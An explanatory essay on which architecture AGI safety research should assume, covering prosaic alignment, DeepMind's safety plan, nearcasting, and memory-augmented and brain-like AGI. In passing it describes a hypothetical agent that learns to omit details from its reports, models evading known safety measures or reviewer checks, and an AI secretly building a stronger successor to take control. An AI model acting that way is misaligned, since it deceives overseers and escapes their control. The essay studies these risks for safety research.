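# Choosing which AI architecture to prepare for: safety research before the first AGI

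## What a safety agenda assumes about the architecture of AGI

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. Some of this research concerns products already on sale, and some prepares for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Researchers preparing for AGI have to choose what to study before it exists, and a good choice depends on how people eventually build it.

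Most current safety work assumes that AGI will descend from large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A smaller body of work assumes some other design, or tries to assume none. How useful the research turns out to be can depend on these assumptions. For example, a monitor that flags signs of deception in an AI's written reasoning will help if AGI reasons in writing, but will probably be useless otherwise. Theorems about perfectly rational agents will matter to the extent that a real AGI resembles that ideal. Researchers cannot yet check either assumption.

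### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ considerably in how capable a system must be. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures them with the kinds of tests psychologists use on people.

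Other definitions name a percentile. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind split AGI into levels. According to *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), their "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, plans for a higher level on the same scale, a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *How Far Are We From AGI* also describes a test from the forecasting site Metaculus that includes a physical task, the robotic assembly of a model car.

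These differences directly affect the question of architecture. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that it had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man named a definition or a test, and the field has no generally accepted test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported doubts among independent evaluators, including the organisers of a benchmark on which Astra had scored almost perfectly in one configuration. They said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

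A forecast that "LLMs will reach AGI first" means little unless the forecaster defines AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom George Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, holds that AGI came with the first systems to master language. If he is right, the first AGI was an LLM and there is nothing left to forecast. Joscha Bach, whom Musser also interviewed, thinks that a truly intelligent system would learn far better from far less text, so a different design could still reach AGI first. For safety purposes, the more demanding definitions are usually the relevant ones, because the severe risks come from systems with broad and high ability, whatever earlier systems were called.

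### How developers turn a language model into an agent

An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. In the first stage of training, the network processes an enormous amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions of the next word. As Agüera y Arcas told Musser, predicting text well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world that the text describes.

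Developers then train the network further so that it acts as an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. More recently, developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes significant gains in capability over the preceding year to such techniques, which let a system use more computing power on each question.

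Developers turn a model into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software, called scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a goal, passes its requests to tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, returns the results, and repeats this until the task is done. Some scaffolds are little more than a clever prompt, while others, as Tomašev and colleagues describe, coordinate several sub-agents with different tools.

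In the standard recipe, the weights stay fixed once training ends. An agent can keep notes and consult them later, but its network does not change with use. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists continual learning, in which a system learns during use and retains what it learns, among the problems researchers must solve before AGI is possible. Whether or not that is right, fixed weights matter to safety research now because they let a developer test a model before release and expect the same network to be running afterwards.

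### How recent an ancestor?

The architecture of an AI system is its broad design, including how it learns. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) similarly treats an architecture as a specification of components, the interfaces between them and the permitted ways of wiring them together, rather than a specific algorithm. Machine learning engineers often use the word more narrowly for the wiring of a neural network, such as the transformer used in nearly all current LLMs. "Network architecture" is a clearer name for this narrower sense. A paradigm is a research tradition built around one family of architectures.

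These definitions still leave many cases unclear, such as whether a future system that uses a transformer but learns continually would have "the same architecture" as today's chatbots, or whether a deep neural network that was never trained on text would.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander arranges the history of LLMs as an evolutionary tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the LLM in 2017, RLHF and chatbots in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. Current chatbots share a very recent common ancestor with each other and only a remote one with everything else that descends from the perceptron. Alexander asks which common ancestor AGI and LLMs will share, which replaces a yes-or-no question about "new paradigms" with a question about how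 closely the two will be related.

The tree also shows how critics of LLMs disagree with one another. On Alexander's reading, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects the first AGI to come from deep learning but not from LLMs, so he would place the split around 2017. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects a combination of deep learning and something else. *The AI Race* places the split earlier, calling deep neural networks in general poor candidates for AGI. Alexander thinks that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning.

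Public debate tends to oversimplify the choice of architecture. Fortune (2026) covered the dispute around the Davos meeting in January, contrasting those who want "a completely different approach" with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who say their models are close to rivalling human intelligence. A different approach could mean dropping the methods used to build chatbots but keeping deep learning, or dropping both. A safety researcher would respond to the two cases very differently.

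### Broad and narrow versions of "the current paradigm"

Shah and colleagues state their assumption openly, which most safety papers do not. They assume that the current paradigm will continue to be the main way of increasing AI capability for the foreseeable future, largely because it has a good record and no mature rival. They define that paradigm by

- the scaling up of computation and data;
- the central role of learning and search in turning computation and data into capability;
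- algorithmic innovations that make learning and search more efficient.

This definition is broad. Its examples include LLMs and the kind of system that mastered the board game Go, which combined deep reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) with a search through possible moves. Tools and scaffolding also count as part of the paradigm. The sort of AGI Alexander attributes to LeCun, with deep learning but no LLM, would probably fit the definition easily. Someone who means "a transformer that developers pretrain on text and then refine with human feedback" is describing a much narrower class of systems.

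Both usages are acceptable, but they have different drawbacks. A wider class of designs is at least as likely to contain the first AGI as any narrower class inside it, but fewer facts hold for every member, so a safety researcher learns less from knowing that AGI will belong to it. The table gives an example in which each class contains the one above it. The percentages are illustrative, not estimates.

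| Class of designs | Illustrative chance that it contains the first AGI | What a safety researcher could take as given |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs with today's training | 50% | Heavy exposure to human text; some reasoning in readable words; fixed weights during use |
| All deep learning systems | 85% | Abilities stored in learned weights, which researchers can inspect and train further |
| All systems that learn | 97% | Behaviour that depends on training or experience, so that no programmer specified all of it |

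Two researchers can accept every number in the table and still seem to disagree about whether "the paradigm" will hold, because they define it differently. One uses the term to mean deep learning and says that it will very probably hold. The other uses it to mean LLMs with today's training and puts the chance at about 50%. Conversely, two people can both predict that the paradigm will hold and be preparing for quite different machines.

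The monitor that reads written reasoning depends on the assumption in the top row. If the numbers were right, it would have about an even chance of being relevant, and it could be very useful if it was. A method for finding out what a network has stored in its weights depends only on the assumption in the middle row, so it is more likely to be relevant, though it may help less with any particular system. The assumption in the bottom row is nearly certain, but it supports almost no specific method.

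The bottom row does support some safety research. Shah and colleagues derive a surprising amount from premises almost as general, and none of it requires a transformer. They reason that if learning and search are central, developers need an accurate signal of whether an AI's action is good or bad. That leads them to amplified oversight, in which AI systems help humans judge work that humans could not judge alone. A good signal will take many resources to produce and will cover only the situations that arise in training. So they also want training that deliberately seeks out situations where the system fails, and monitors that use few resources and pass only suspicious cases to the more resource-intensive overseer.

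Still, their plan is narrower in places than their definition. They concentrate on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) whose capabilities come from gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights. Because AGI could come soon, they also favour measures that developers can easily apply to their current machine learning process. They set aside goal drift, the danger that a system which reasons or learns powerfully while in use ends up with different goals from those it had after training. In their view, present systems seem too weak at such learning for the danger to arise yet, and might stay so without significant architectural innovation. They expect many of their techniques to extend to this case.

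A system with strong continual learning could therefore fit the plan's definition of the current paradigm, since scale, learning and search would all remain central to it, and still pose a risk that the plan leaves for later. When an agenda says it assumes the current paradigm, it is worth checking which facts about current systems its methods rely on, because those facts, more than the definition, determine how the agenda would fare if AGI turned out differently.

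### The main candidates

Six designs come up repeatedly in discussions of the first AGI.

- Scaled LLMs: the present recipe with more computation, more data and better training. This is the plainest form of what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called prosaic AGI, an AGI that developers build without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works.
- LLMs with added memory and planning. Here an LLM remains at the core, but developers give it lasting memory or continual learning, and a better ability to break a long task into nested smaller ones. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* calls this last ability hierarchical planning, and points out that even making a sandwich involves it.
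- Brain-like AGI, a term that Steven Byrnes uses for AGI built on the main learning principles of the human brain. It would not copy any particular brain, would not need to imitate individual neurons, and could have motives quite unlike a person's.
- Systems built on learned world models. A world model is an internal simulation of how things behave, which lets a system work out what an action would cause before taking it. TechRadar's *AGI is a pipe dream until we solve one big problem* lists it among the most discussed alternatives to chatbots, next to neurosymbolic systems, which join deep learning to the explicit logic of older AI.
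- Patchwork AGI, in which general capability first appears in a group of cooperating agents, none of which is an AGI alone.
- Whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of one particular brain on a computer.

The candidates on this list overlap. An LLM with good enough memory and planning might use several of the brain's learning principles. Byrnes's category also overlaps with the world-model category, because brains appear to contain world models. Anyone assigning probabilities to these candidates has to define their boundaries first, or they will count the same future system twice.

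Patchwork AGI differs from the others because it describes an arrangement of systems and leaves open how each one works. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate it with a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, another searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and another writes code to analyse trends. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. A group that covered enough kinds of task might reach general intelligence even if every agent in it remained an ordinary LLM product. Humans might also do some of the narrow jobs.

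Nothing would have changed on Alexander's tree, so a researcher who had bet on LLMs would have bet correctly, but much of the safety work could still miss the problem. Tomašev and colleagues observe that most current methods, including RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring, are designed for a single powerful system. There might be no single system to test before release, and no clear date on which AGI arrived. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their plan for preventing misuse. If a dangerous ability came from combining components that are each easy to reproduce, a bad actor could rebuild a component without its safeguards. An assumption about architecture therefore includes an assumption about where one system ends and another begins, and safety researchers state this second assumption even less often.

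### Three stances

Faced with these candidates, researchers have broadly taken one of three positions.

Many safety agendas assume that AGI will have an architecture like today's. Researchers following them study current LLMs and agents, and expect that what they learn will apply to AGI or can be adapted as the technology changes. This approach is attractive because they can run experiments and often see when a method fails. They can work from this assumption without being confident in it. Shah and colleagues call the continuation of the current paradigm the most plausible course, but say that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm replaced it.

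Other agendas try not to assume any design. The main example is agent foundations, mathematical research on idealised agents that is meant to hold whatever the architecture. Its practitioners ask, for instance, what it would take for an agent to accept correction from humans, without specifying whether the agent is a transformer, a simulated brain or something not yet invented. They work at or below the bottom of the table, and hope to prove enough to make up for how little they can take as given. They still assume that an idealised agent resembles the real system in the respects that matter.

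The remaining position is to predict in some detail how the first AGI will differ from present systems, and then look for the safety problems those differences would create. The prediction can stay close to current technology. For example, someone who expects LLMs with lasting memory can ask today whether an agent's goals would survive months of learning on the job. The prediction can also depart much further from current technology, as when Byrnes reasons from neuroscience about the motives of a brain-like AGI that no one yet knows how to build. A detailed prediction gives the researcher more to work with than agent foundations does, and it can cover dangers that no existing system shows. But it can also be wrong, and adding detail creates more ways for it to be wrong.

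## The case for studying the AI that already exists

Researchers who study today's AI systems can give several reasons why their work should help with AGI. Paul Christiano made an early version of the case in 2016, claiming only that prosaic AGI had a reasonable chance of happening. Google DeepMind included a more confident version in its 2025 safety plan. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, developed another version for questions of strategy. All three versions rely partly on the fact that researchers can already work on this kind of AI.

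### Christiano's argument for prosaic alignment

Christiano's November 2016 essay is about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. He expected developers to train a prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning, and he saw no way to use that technique for anything except a concrete, easily calculated reward. His example was an organisation run by software that learns to maximise the organisation's profit. It might outcompete human firms by selling cheaper goods, manipulating people or influencing government policy. Its shareholders might benefit only while they controlled its hardware or its reward signal.

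Researchers could already write code that might conceivably become a superhuman system, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment, but nobody knew how to write code for their ideas about better alignment. Christiano did not expect this gap to close by itself, because building a prosaic AGI would not necessarily teach anyone how to align it. If researchers could do nothing useful in advance, they would probably still be stuck when it arrived.

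He concluded that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. His case rests on four premises.

First, he held that the work can start immediately. He thought the problem was nearly as tractable in 2016 as it would be once researchers had a prosaic AGI to study. Having the real system might make them several times more efficient, but it would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to knowing what to do.

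He also thought that the unknown details matter little at this stage. The proposals of the time depended only weakly on details such as the network architecture or how the weights were adjusted. An approach that worked for even one setting of those details would be a major advance, and only then would it make sense to ask how much the approach depended on the setting. Even if each setting needed its own solution, he argued, knowing the right setting in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely setting.

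Another premise is that lessons partly carry over, because whatever AGI people eventually build will probably use many of the techniques a prosaic AGI would use and share the difficulties those techniques create. Christiano thought that working with a concrete, available model was one of the best ways to make progress, even for someone certain that the field's understanding of AI would change fundamentally before AGI was built.

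Finally, he argued that if AGI comes soon, it is more likely to be prosaic, because there is less time for anyone to invent a fundamentally new approach. Alignment work done today would also count for more (perhaps ten times more, he guessed), because later researchers would have less time to solve the problem. Someone who accepts both points can reasonably give prosaic AGI more attention than its overall probability would suggest.

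Christiano put that probability at more than 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against prosaic AGI, and over the previous 30 years learning algorithms with plenty of computation had done surprisingly well against methods that require an understanding of how to think. He added that someone forced in 1990 to describe a concrete way AGI might work could easily have put 10–20% on the same cluster of possibilities. He made that 1990 estimate in hindsight, so it adds little support.

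The low figure strengthens the argument, because a reader can doubt that AGI will be prosaic and still accept most of the essay. But a 10% chance would also justify work on any other design that was equally likely and dangerous. Prosaic AGI stood out in 2016 because researchers could describe it well enough to begin work. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that work can start now.

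### What has changed since 2016

Safety researchers once treated prosaic AGI as a possibility worth preparing for, and now they generally expect it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarises interviews from March 2023 to February 2024, in which many respondents expected the first human-level AI to belong to the same paradigm as GPT-4, probably with more scale, some new tweaks and scaffolding. Christiano's forecasts of timing stayed moderate. In 2016 he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years, if prosaic AGI was possible. Later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave advanced AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

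The work has changed even more. Christiano complained that no alignment proposal was "shovel-ready". According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky now sees many shovel-ready projects with clear goals, and lists 39 he would like people to take up. Rohin Shah, the first author of DeepMind's plan, told Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that his team mostly knows what it needs to do. He said the difficulty is building safety features into a product that has to meet perhaps a hundred other requirements, because a change that helps meet one can unexpectedly interfere with another.

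The word "prosaic" now also covers more modest work. Christiano wanted methods that would keep working at very high levels of capability. Shah described prosaic alignment research to Wiblin as looking at what is going wrong now, forecasting what will go wrong with the next few models over perhaps a year, and fixing those problems with ordinary machine learning research. A researcher can do this without a general solution to alignment, as long as each generation of models resembles the one before.

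These changes strengthen the premise that work can start now, but they weaken the premise that details matter little. Christiano had said that details might eventually become critical, and for some methods they now have. As an example, Shah said that two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of adding alignment research to a model's pretraining data so that the model could help with such research. Although the architecture hardly changed in those years, people came to hold nearly the opposite view, that developers should filter this text out. A model that reads a lot about malicious AIs might learn to act like one, and a model that knows its developer's safety measures in detail could evade them more easily.

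Shah and colleagues similarly write, in general terms, that mitigations are much easier to design once researchers know how a capability will arise, and they use this as a reason to postpone work on some of the more speculative risks. Christiano's claim is more convincing for early theoretical work, where the aim is to find any solution at all, than for the engineering that now occupies much of the field.

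### The reply that prosaic alignment is infeasible

Christiano's essay also considers an objection that he attributes to some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their view, aligning a prosaic AGI is probably infeasible, and people will most likely have to understand intelligence much more deeply before they can build an aligned AGI. If AGI arrives before that understanding does, humanity is in serious trouble. If they are right, the high probability of prosaic AGI is a reason for alarm but only a weak reason to work on prosaic alignment.

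Christiano gives two answers. The first is that nobody should be confident that the problem is infeasible. Showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible solution, including those no one has thought of yet. He compares this to the difficulty of showing that no attacker could ever break into a given computer system. The arguments for infeasibility fell far short of that standard. Even if their conclusion was correct, serious attempts on the problem would probably reveal more precisely why it is so hard.

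His other answer is that if aligning prosaic AGI is infeasible, that would be extremely important to know. It would mean that safety researchers could not quickly catch up after someone built a prosaic AGI, so avoiding catastrophe would depend on coordination between the people building it. Strong evidence of infeasibility would change safety researchers' priorities, and Christiano thought AI researchers would probably need to see it before they seriously considered building AI in a different way.

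Both answers are good reasons to do some work on prosaic alignment, but weaker reasons to make it the largest focus. Someone might, hypothetically, give prosaic alignment a 5% chance of success and a deeper theory of intelligence a 20% chance. They could agree that nobody has proved prosaic alignment infeasible and still prefer to work on the theory. The answer about evidence also assumes that research could produce it, but ten years of failed attempts might show only that the problem is hard.

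Progress in LLMs has since changed the dispute but not settled it. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses an old MIRI parable in which a genie, asked to get someone's mother out of a building, throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. Critics say LLMs have shown this worry to be mistaken, because the models understand common sense and largely do what users intend. The post paraphrases MIRI's reply as saying that the hard part was always making an AI care about human values, not making it understand them.

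Experiments on existing models can show a good deal about whether the models understand human values, but less about whether they care about them, because a model that cares and one that only knows what its testers want to see could behave identically in a test. Shah told Wiblin that he finds catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a lot of effort, but that no existing argument persuades him to expect it by default.

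### DeepMind's assumption that the current paradigm will continue

Christiano's argument required only that prosaic AGI be reasonably likely, whereas Shah and colleagues plan on the current paradigm continuing. Because they think very capable AI could plausibly exist by 2030, they want an "anytime" approach to safety, one that developers could implement at short notice. They also argue on pragmatic grounds that nobody could develop an effective strategy without at least a basic model of how people will build AI.

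Two things would prove the assumption false. The paradigm could hit a wall, with progress slowing to a crawl before AI becomes capable enough to cause severe harm. Or the field could go through a paradigm shift and abandon current methods for new ones. The authors make six claims in reply:

1. Growth in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency has driven long-run progress in AI.
2. All of these can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for another five years.
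3. That growth will continue to produce meaningful gains in capability.
4. The current paradigm has a large head start over any new rival in expertise and capital.
5. As long as it keeps delivering progress, there is less incentive to invest in alternatives.
6. There is little evidence of any mature alternative with similar promise or a similar rate of progress.

Claims 1 to 3 are the case against progress hitting a wall. The authors consider the historical claim strongly supported. For the claim about future growth, they rely mainly on a 2024 analysis of training runs, the computations that produce new models. The computation used in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone adoption at its peak in the 1980s. The analysis found that none of four possible obstacles (electricity, chips, data, and the minimum time a computation needs to pass through a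 large network) need prevent a run in 2030 with about 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4. It was less certain that companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars such a run would cost. The authors are more cautious about claim 3, because a method that has so far turned computation into capability could stop doing so.

Claims 4 to 6, which concern a paradigm shift, appear in a shorter section on the difficulties facing alternative paradigms. Companies have built data centres for current methods and would be reluctant to make them obsolete, while universities and employers have trained a large workforce to use those methods. Research on unproven alternatives is riskier and usually takes longer to produce results. However, the authors acknowledge that the rising cost of training gives developers a growing incentive to look for something cheaper. They know of no existing rival,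 mature or nascent, that comes close to competing, but they add that this is not conclusive, because the history of science contains many paradigm shifts and they cannot know everything in development.

Some of the evidence cited for claim 1 counts against claim 4. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods based on learning and search eventually beat more specialised approaches. The specialists in those fields had expertise and a head start too, but they lost once enough computation became available. A head start probably slows a rival down, but it does not show whether a better method exists.

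Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, called DeepMind's defence of the assumption "strong and convincing", though he thought DeepMind should be more uncertain. The assumption is easier to defend because it is broad. Daniel Filan (2025), in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, asked Albanie, who contributed mainly to the paper's section on assumptions, what would violate it. Albanie said that dropping transformers would not, and that even evolutionary search, which can improve a system without calculating how to adjust each weight, would arguably fit. He said that uploaded human brains would fall outside the paradigm, as would highly logical systems that gained their abilities without learning or search. He struggled to think of other good examples.

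Filan then proposed a harder case, an idealised rational agent that calculates probabilities explicitly and improves with more computation. Albanie thought this would require "pretty heavy revisiting" of parts of the plan, because its account of alignment relies on core machine learning concepts. Filan replied that much of the work on oversight already makes sense in terms of such agents. They did not settle how much of the plan would still apply, but the exchange suggests that DeepMind might have to rewrite some of its methods even for a system much less exotic than an uploaded brain.

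### A wall and a shift would have different consequences

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they could be wrong about the current paradigm in two ways, with very different consequences. If it stops producing progress, much of their research becomes less relevant, but the plan fails "relatively gracefully", because AI would not become capable enough to cause the harms they worry about. The loss would mostly be wasted effort. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, AI could keep advancing towards dangerous capabilities while many of the planned safeguards no longer fit. They write that they would then need to fundamentally reconsider their approach.

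The section's strongest evidence is the measurements behind claims 1 to 3, but they mostly show that a wall is unlikely, and a wall is the less dangerous failure. They are also some indirect evidence against a shift, since developers have less reason to abandon methods that still work. The rest of the case against a shift depends on arguments about incentives and on the absence of a visible rival.

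The two failures are also connected, because a wall could lead to a shift. Claim 5 is that interest in alternatives stays low if the current paradigm keeps producing results. If it stopped, many skilled researchers would have a strong reason to look elsewhere.

Suppose, for illustration, that the current paradigm has a 20% chance of hitting a wall. If it does, there is a 30% chance that another paradigm produces AGI, and if it doesn't, the chance is 5%. The total probability of AGI from another paradigm is then 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 10%. Cases where the current paradigm stalls first account for 6 of those 10 percentage points, so someone who treated every wall as a graceful failure would miss most of the danger from a paradigm shift.

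A stall in LLM progress would at least give safety researchers some warning, because developers would probably need time to make a new approach competitive, and researchers could use that time to prepare for it. A superior method that appeared while LLMs were still improving would give much less notice. DeepMind's plan depends on someone noticing either development early enough to change course. DeepMind expects to revise its assumptions and argues only from evidence about the period to 2030. When Filan asked how long after 2030 the arguments would hold, Albanie gave no date and said that DeepMind would very likely have replanned by then.

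### Nearcasting

Karnofsky's version of the argument covers strategy as well as technical research. He noted that many actions helpful under one theory of AI development would do harm under another. He therefore proposed nearcasting, which means answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's. By transformative AI he means AI that could dramatically speed up scientific and technological progress. One form of the assumption adds that developers build it soon, with methods like their present ones. The name comes from "nowcasting", such as the website FiveThirtyEight's estimates of who would win an election held that day.

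In Karnofsky's main example, a fictional company called Magma has good reason to think it could develop transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its systems by giving them human feedback on a wide range of tasks. It can also hold back a system for 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe one in the meantime. The scenario leaves room for network architectures that improve on the transformer, but AI still learns by what Karnofsky loosely calls trial and error. Fixing these details makes it possible to ask what Magma should do with the extra months.

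Karnofsky's case for nearcasting resembles Christiano's point about timing. A nearcast is most likely to be accurate if transformative AI comes especially soon, which is also when people would have the least time to respond to events. He adds that the world would then be most likely to be taken by surprise, so the few people who had been paying attention could make an unusually large difference. People can also repeat the exercise every few years and see how their conclusions change. He considers this one of the few available ways to learn from experience, though not a good one.

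Nearcasts can't be checked against a result the way election forecasts can. Karnofsky expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. He also acknowledges that his own scenario, in which transformative AI is a year away and the world has barely changed, requires an extremely fast transition. He names this as a key way in which reality will probably differ.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes how the path to AGI affects the world it arrives in. If progress happens mostly inside AI companies, which the paper calls a silent intelligence explosion, AGI arrives in a world much like ours, with the main decision-making institutions largely unchanged. If AI greatly accelerates economic growth first, it will be a much bigger political issue by the time anyone can build AGI, and governments may be struggling to keep up with industry.

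A nearcast fits the silent path well and the economic path badly, even if developers use LLMs in both. So nearcasting that assumes current methods involves predicting both technology and society, and one prediction can be right when the other is wrong. In a transformed economy, technical work on LLMs might still be useful, but advice about how Magma should deal with regulators could be out of date.

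### Whether the convenient choice is also the right one

Research on a system that already exists is likely to produce results, but those results may not matter for AGI. Being able to study a system would also have been a reason to study chess programs in 1990, so the argument needs a further reason to expect the results to matter. Christiano points to the likelihood of prosaic AGI, DeepMind to lessons that carry over, and Karnofsky to the high stakes if AGI arrives early.

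How easy a problem is to work on also affects how important people come to believe it is. *The Field of AI Alignment* compares most safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. The post attributes this partly to selection and gives an invented example of two newcomers. Alice works on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, finds the problem very hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, and gets small but tangible results. He keeps his funding, although his results may do nothing for the central problem. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

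The post accepts that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. It assumes that most researchers are looking in the wrong place and tries to explain why, so it gives little independent evidence for that assumption. The selection story does show that the popularity of LLM safety research is weak evidence of its value, because the research would be popular whether or not it was valuable.

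The criticism also applies more to the choice of problem than to the choice of architecture. Alice could have studied her question in an LLM, and a researcher who has picked the right architecture can still pick an unimportant problem. Christiano's essay holds up fairly well against this criticism, because in 2016 he was asking people to work on a problem nobody knew how to solve. The criticism applies more to today's well-defined projects, since the selection process rewards clear deliverables. Shah answers that researchers can also make progress now on the deeper challenges, such as overseeing systems more capable than their overseers. Wiblin questioned how much we can learn about superhuman models from success with current ones.

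The remaining argument for choosing an architecture because it is convenient to study is that other designs can wait. Shah and colleagues argue that researchers can safely postpone work on risks that do not yet appear close, because capabilities tend to grow without large jumps as long as computation and research effort grow steadily. This is reasonable for risks within the current paradigm, but weaker for risks from a new one, because a better method could get far more capability from the same computation and research effort. A new paradigm would also require the most revision to DeepMind's plan.

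The paper describes a focus on current methods as appropriate for the main safety approach of a company at the frontier of AI, but does not claim that everyone should follow the same priorities. It also recommends investing in slower bets, including agent foundations and formal methods. A company building LLMs has to make them safe, whatever comes after them. A university group or charitable funder has no such product, so it needs a separate reason to focus on current methods.

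## Agendas that assume a different architecture, or none

Researchers without a product to make safe are freer to prepare for something other than today's LLMs. Seth Herd and Steven Byrnes, two alignment researchers, have each predicted a design in some detail. Tomašev and colleagues focus on groups of AI systems. MIRI and others have looked for results that would hold whatever people build.

### LLMs with lasting memory, self-monitoring and planning

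Herd spent 23 years in a laboratory that built neural network models of the brain. He expects developers to keep an LLM at the centre of their systems and add three abilities that people have and LLMs largely lack:

- lasting memory, so that the system learns on the job;
- metacognition, which means noticing its own uncertainty and mistakes;
- executive function, which keeps plans and subgoals in order over a long task.

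In 2026 Herd gave a 50–90% chance that the first "takeover-capable" AI will be an LLM with additions like these. A takeover-capable AI, in his sense, could take control of society from humans, perhaps by secretly building a stronger successor that shares its goals. Many definitions of AGI require less than this, so his figure isn't directly comparable with a forecast about the first AGI.

He has scientific and commercial reasons for the estimate. He compares an LLM to the language areas of the human brain, and thinks it could become far more capable if it gained rough equivalents of other areas. He admits the comparison is loose. Companies also have an incentive to build the missing parts, and simple versions already exist, such as the notes and lists of subgoals that coding agents keep.

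Herd thinks most alignment researchers either assume today's architecture or try to assume none, and that too few try to predict the first AGI's design. He wants predictions detailed enough to show where alignment would probably fail. Researchers could then prepare remedies easy enough for a company to use even in a hurry.

Herd's prediction about memory is an example. A network that learns quickly from each new experience tends to overwrite what it already knew. The brain limits this overwriting with a separate system, centred on the hippocampus, which stores new experiences quickly and later replays the important ones so that the rest of the brain can learn them slowly. Herd compares an agent's notes to the fast store and further training of the model to the slow learning. An AI with both could keep learning for months after its developer had finished testing it.

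That could lead to goal drift, the risk DeepMind's plan leaves for later. Herd calls it the alignment stability problem. Suppose a purchasing agent discovers that leaving a detail out of its reports gets orders approved faster. It stores the lesson and applies it to other work, although nobody trained it to mislead anyone. Long reasoning could have a similar effect if the agent reached conclusions about its goals that its developers never intended. Herd expects companies to rely mostly on today's alignment methods, and thinks these will give different results once the model is part of a system that learns and plans.

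One remedy Herd proposes is independent review. Before the agent acts on a plan or stores a new belief, a separate copy of the model checks it. Some coding agents already do a minimal version of this. Herd thinks a highly intelligent model could probably evade the reviewer, so he sees the method as one safeguard among several, for systems only somewhat better than people.

In 2023 Herd expected developers to soon supply memory and executive function through scaffolding. AutoGPT, an early agent of this kind, did not quickly become useful, and Herd now says his predictions were largely wrong about speed and order. They were right about the importance of step-by-step reasoning, and his list of missing abilities has held up better than his predictions of when they would arrive. The order matters for safety because an agent that gains lasting memory before it can recognise its own errors may store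 those errors as things it has learned.

If LLMs became dangerous without lasting memory, much of the work on changing goals would have come too early to help. It would be worse to prepare for LLMs and then see a different architecture overtake them. Herd thinks a brain-like design could plausibly do so, and that design might have no equivalent of a reviewer that relies on an LLM's grasp of ordinary instructions.

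### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm for AGI, and estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance work as if they were the right kind. In his annual review, *My AGI safety research* (2025), he attributes human intelligence to a large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Nobody knows how this algorithm works, but he expects someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or invent something similar.

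Byrnes treats the cortex as proof that at least one learning algorithm leads to general intelligence. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he believes that it starts out more or less random and learns from experience. With hardly any change to this design, people invented farming, science and space rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. The algorithm's description must also be fairly short, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which holds less than 800 megabytes of data.

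Byrnes calls this missing algorithm a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks AI companies are making up for its absence with huge amounts of computation and separate engineering for each new skill. To get an LLM to run a restaurant, for instance, a company might collect thousands of files from successful owners or build a simulated restaurant to train it in. A person can take over a restaurant and learn on the job, and Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to learn the same way.

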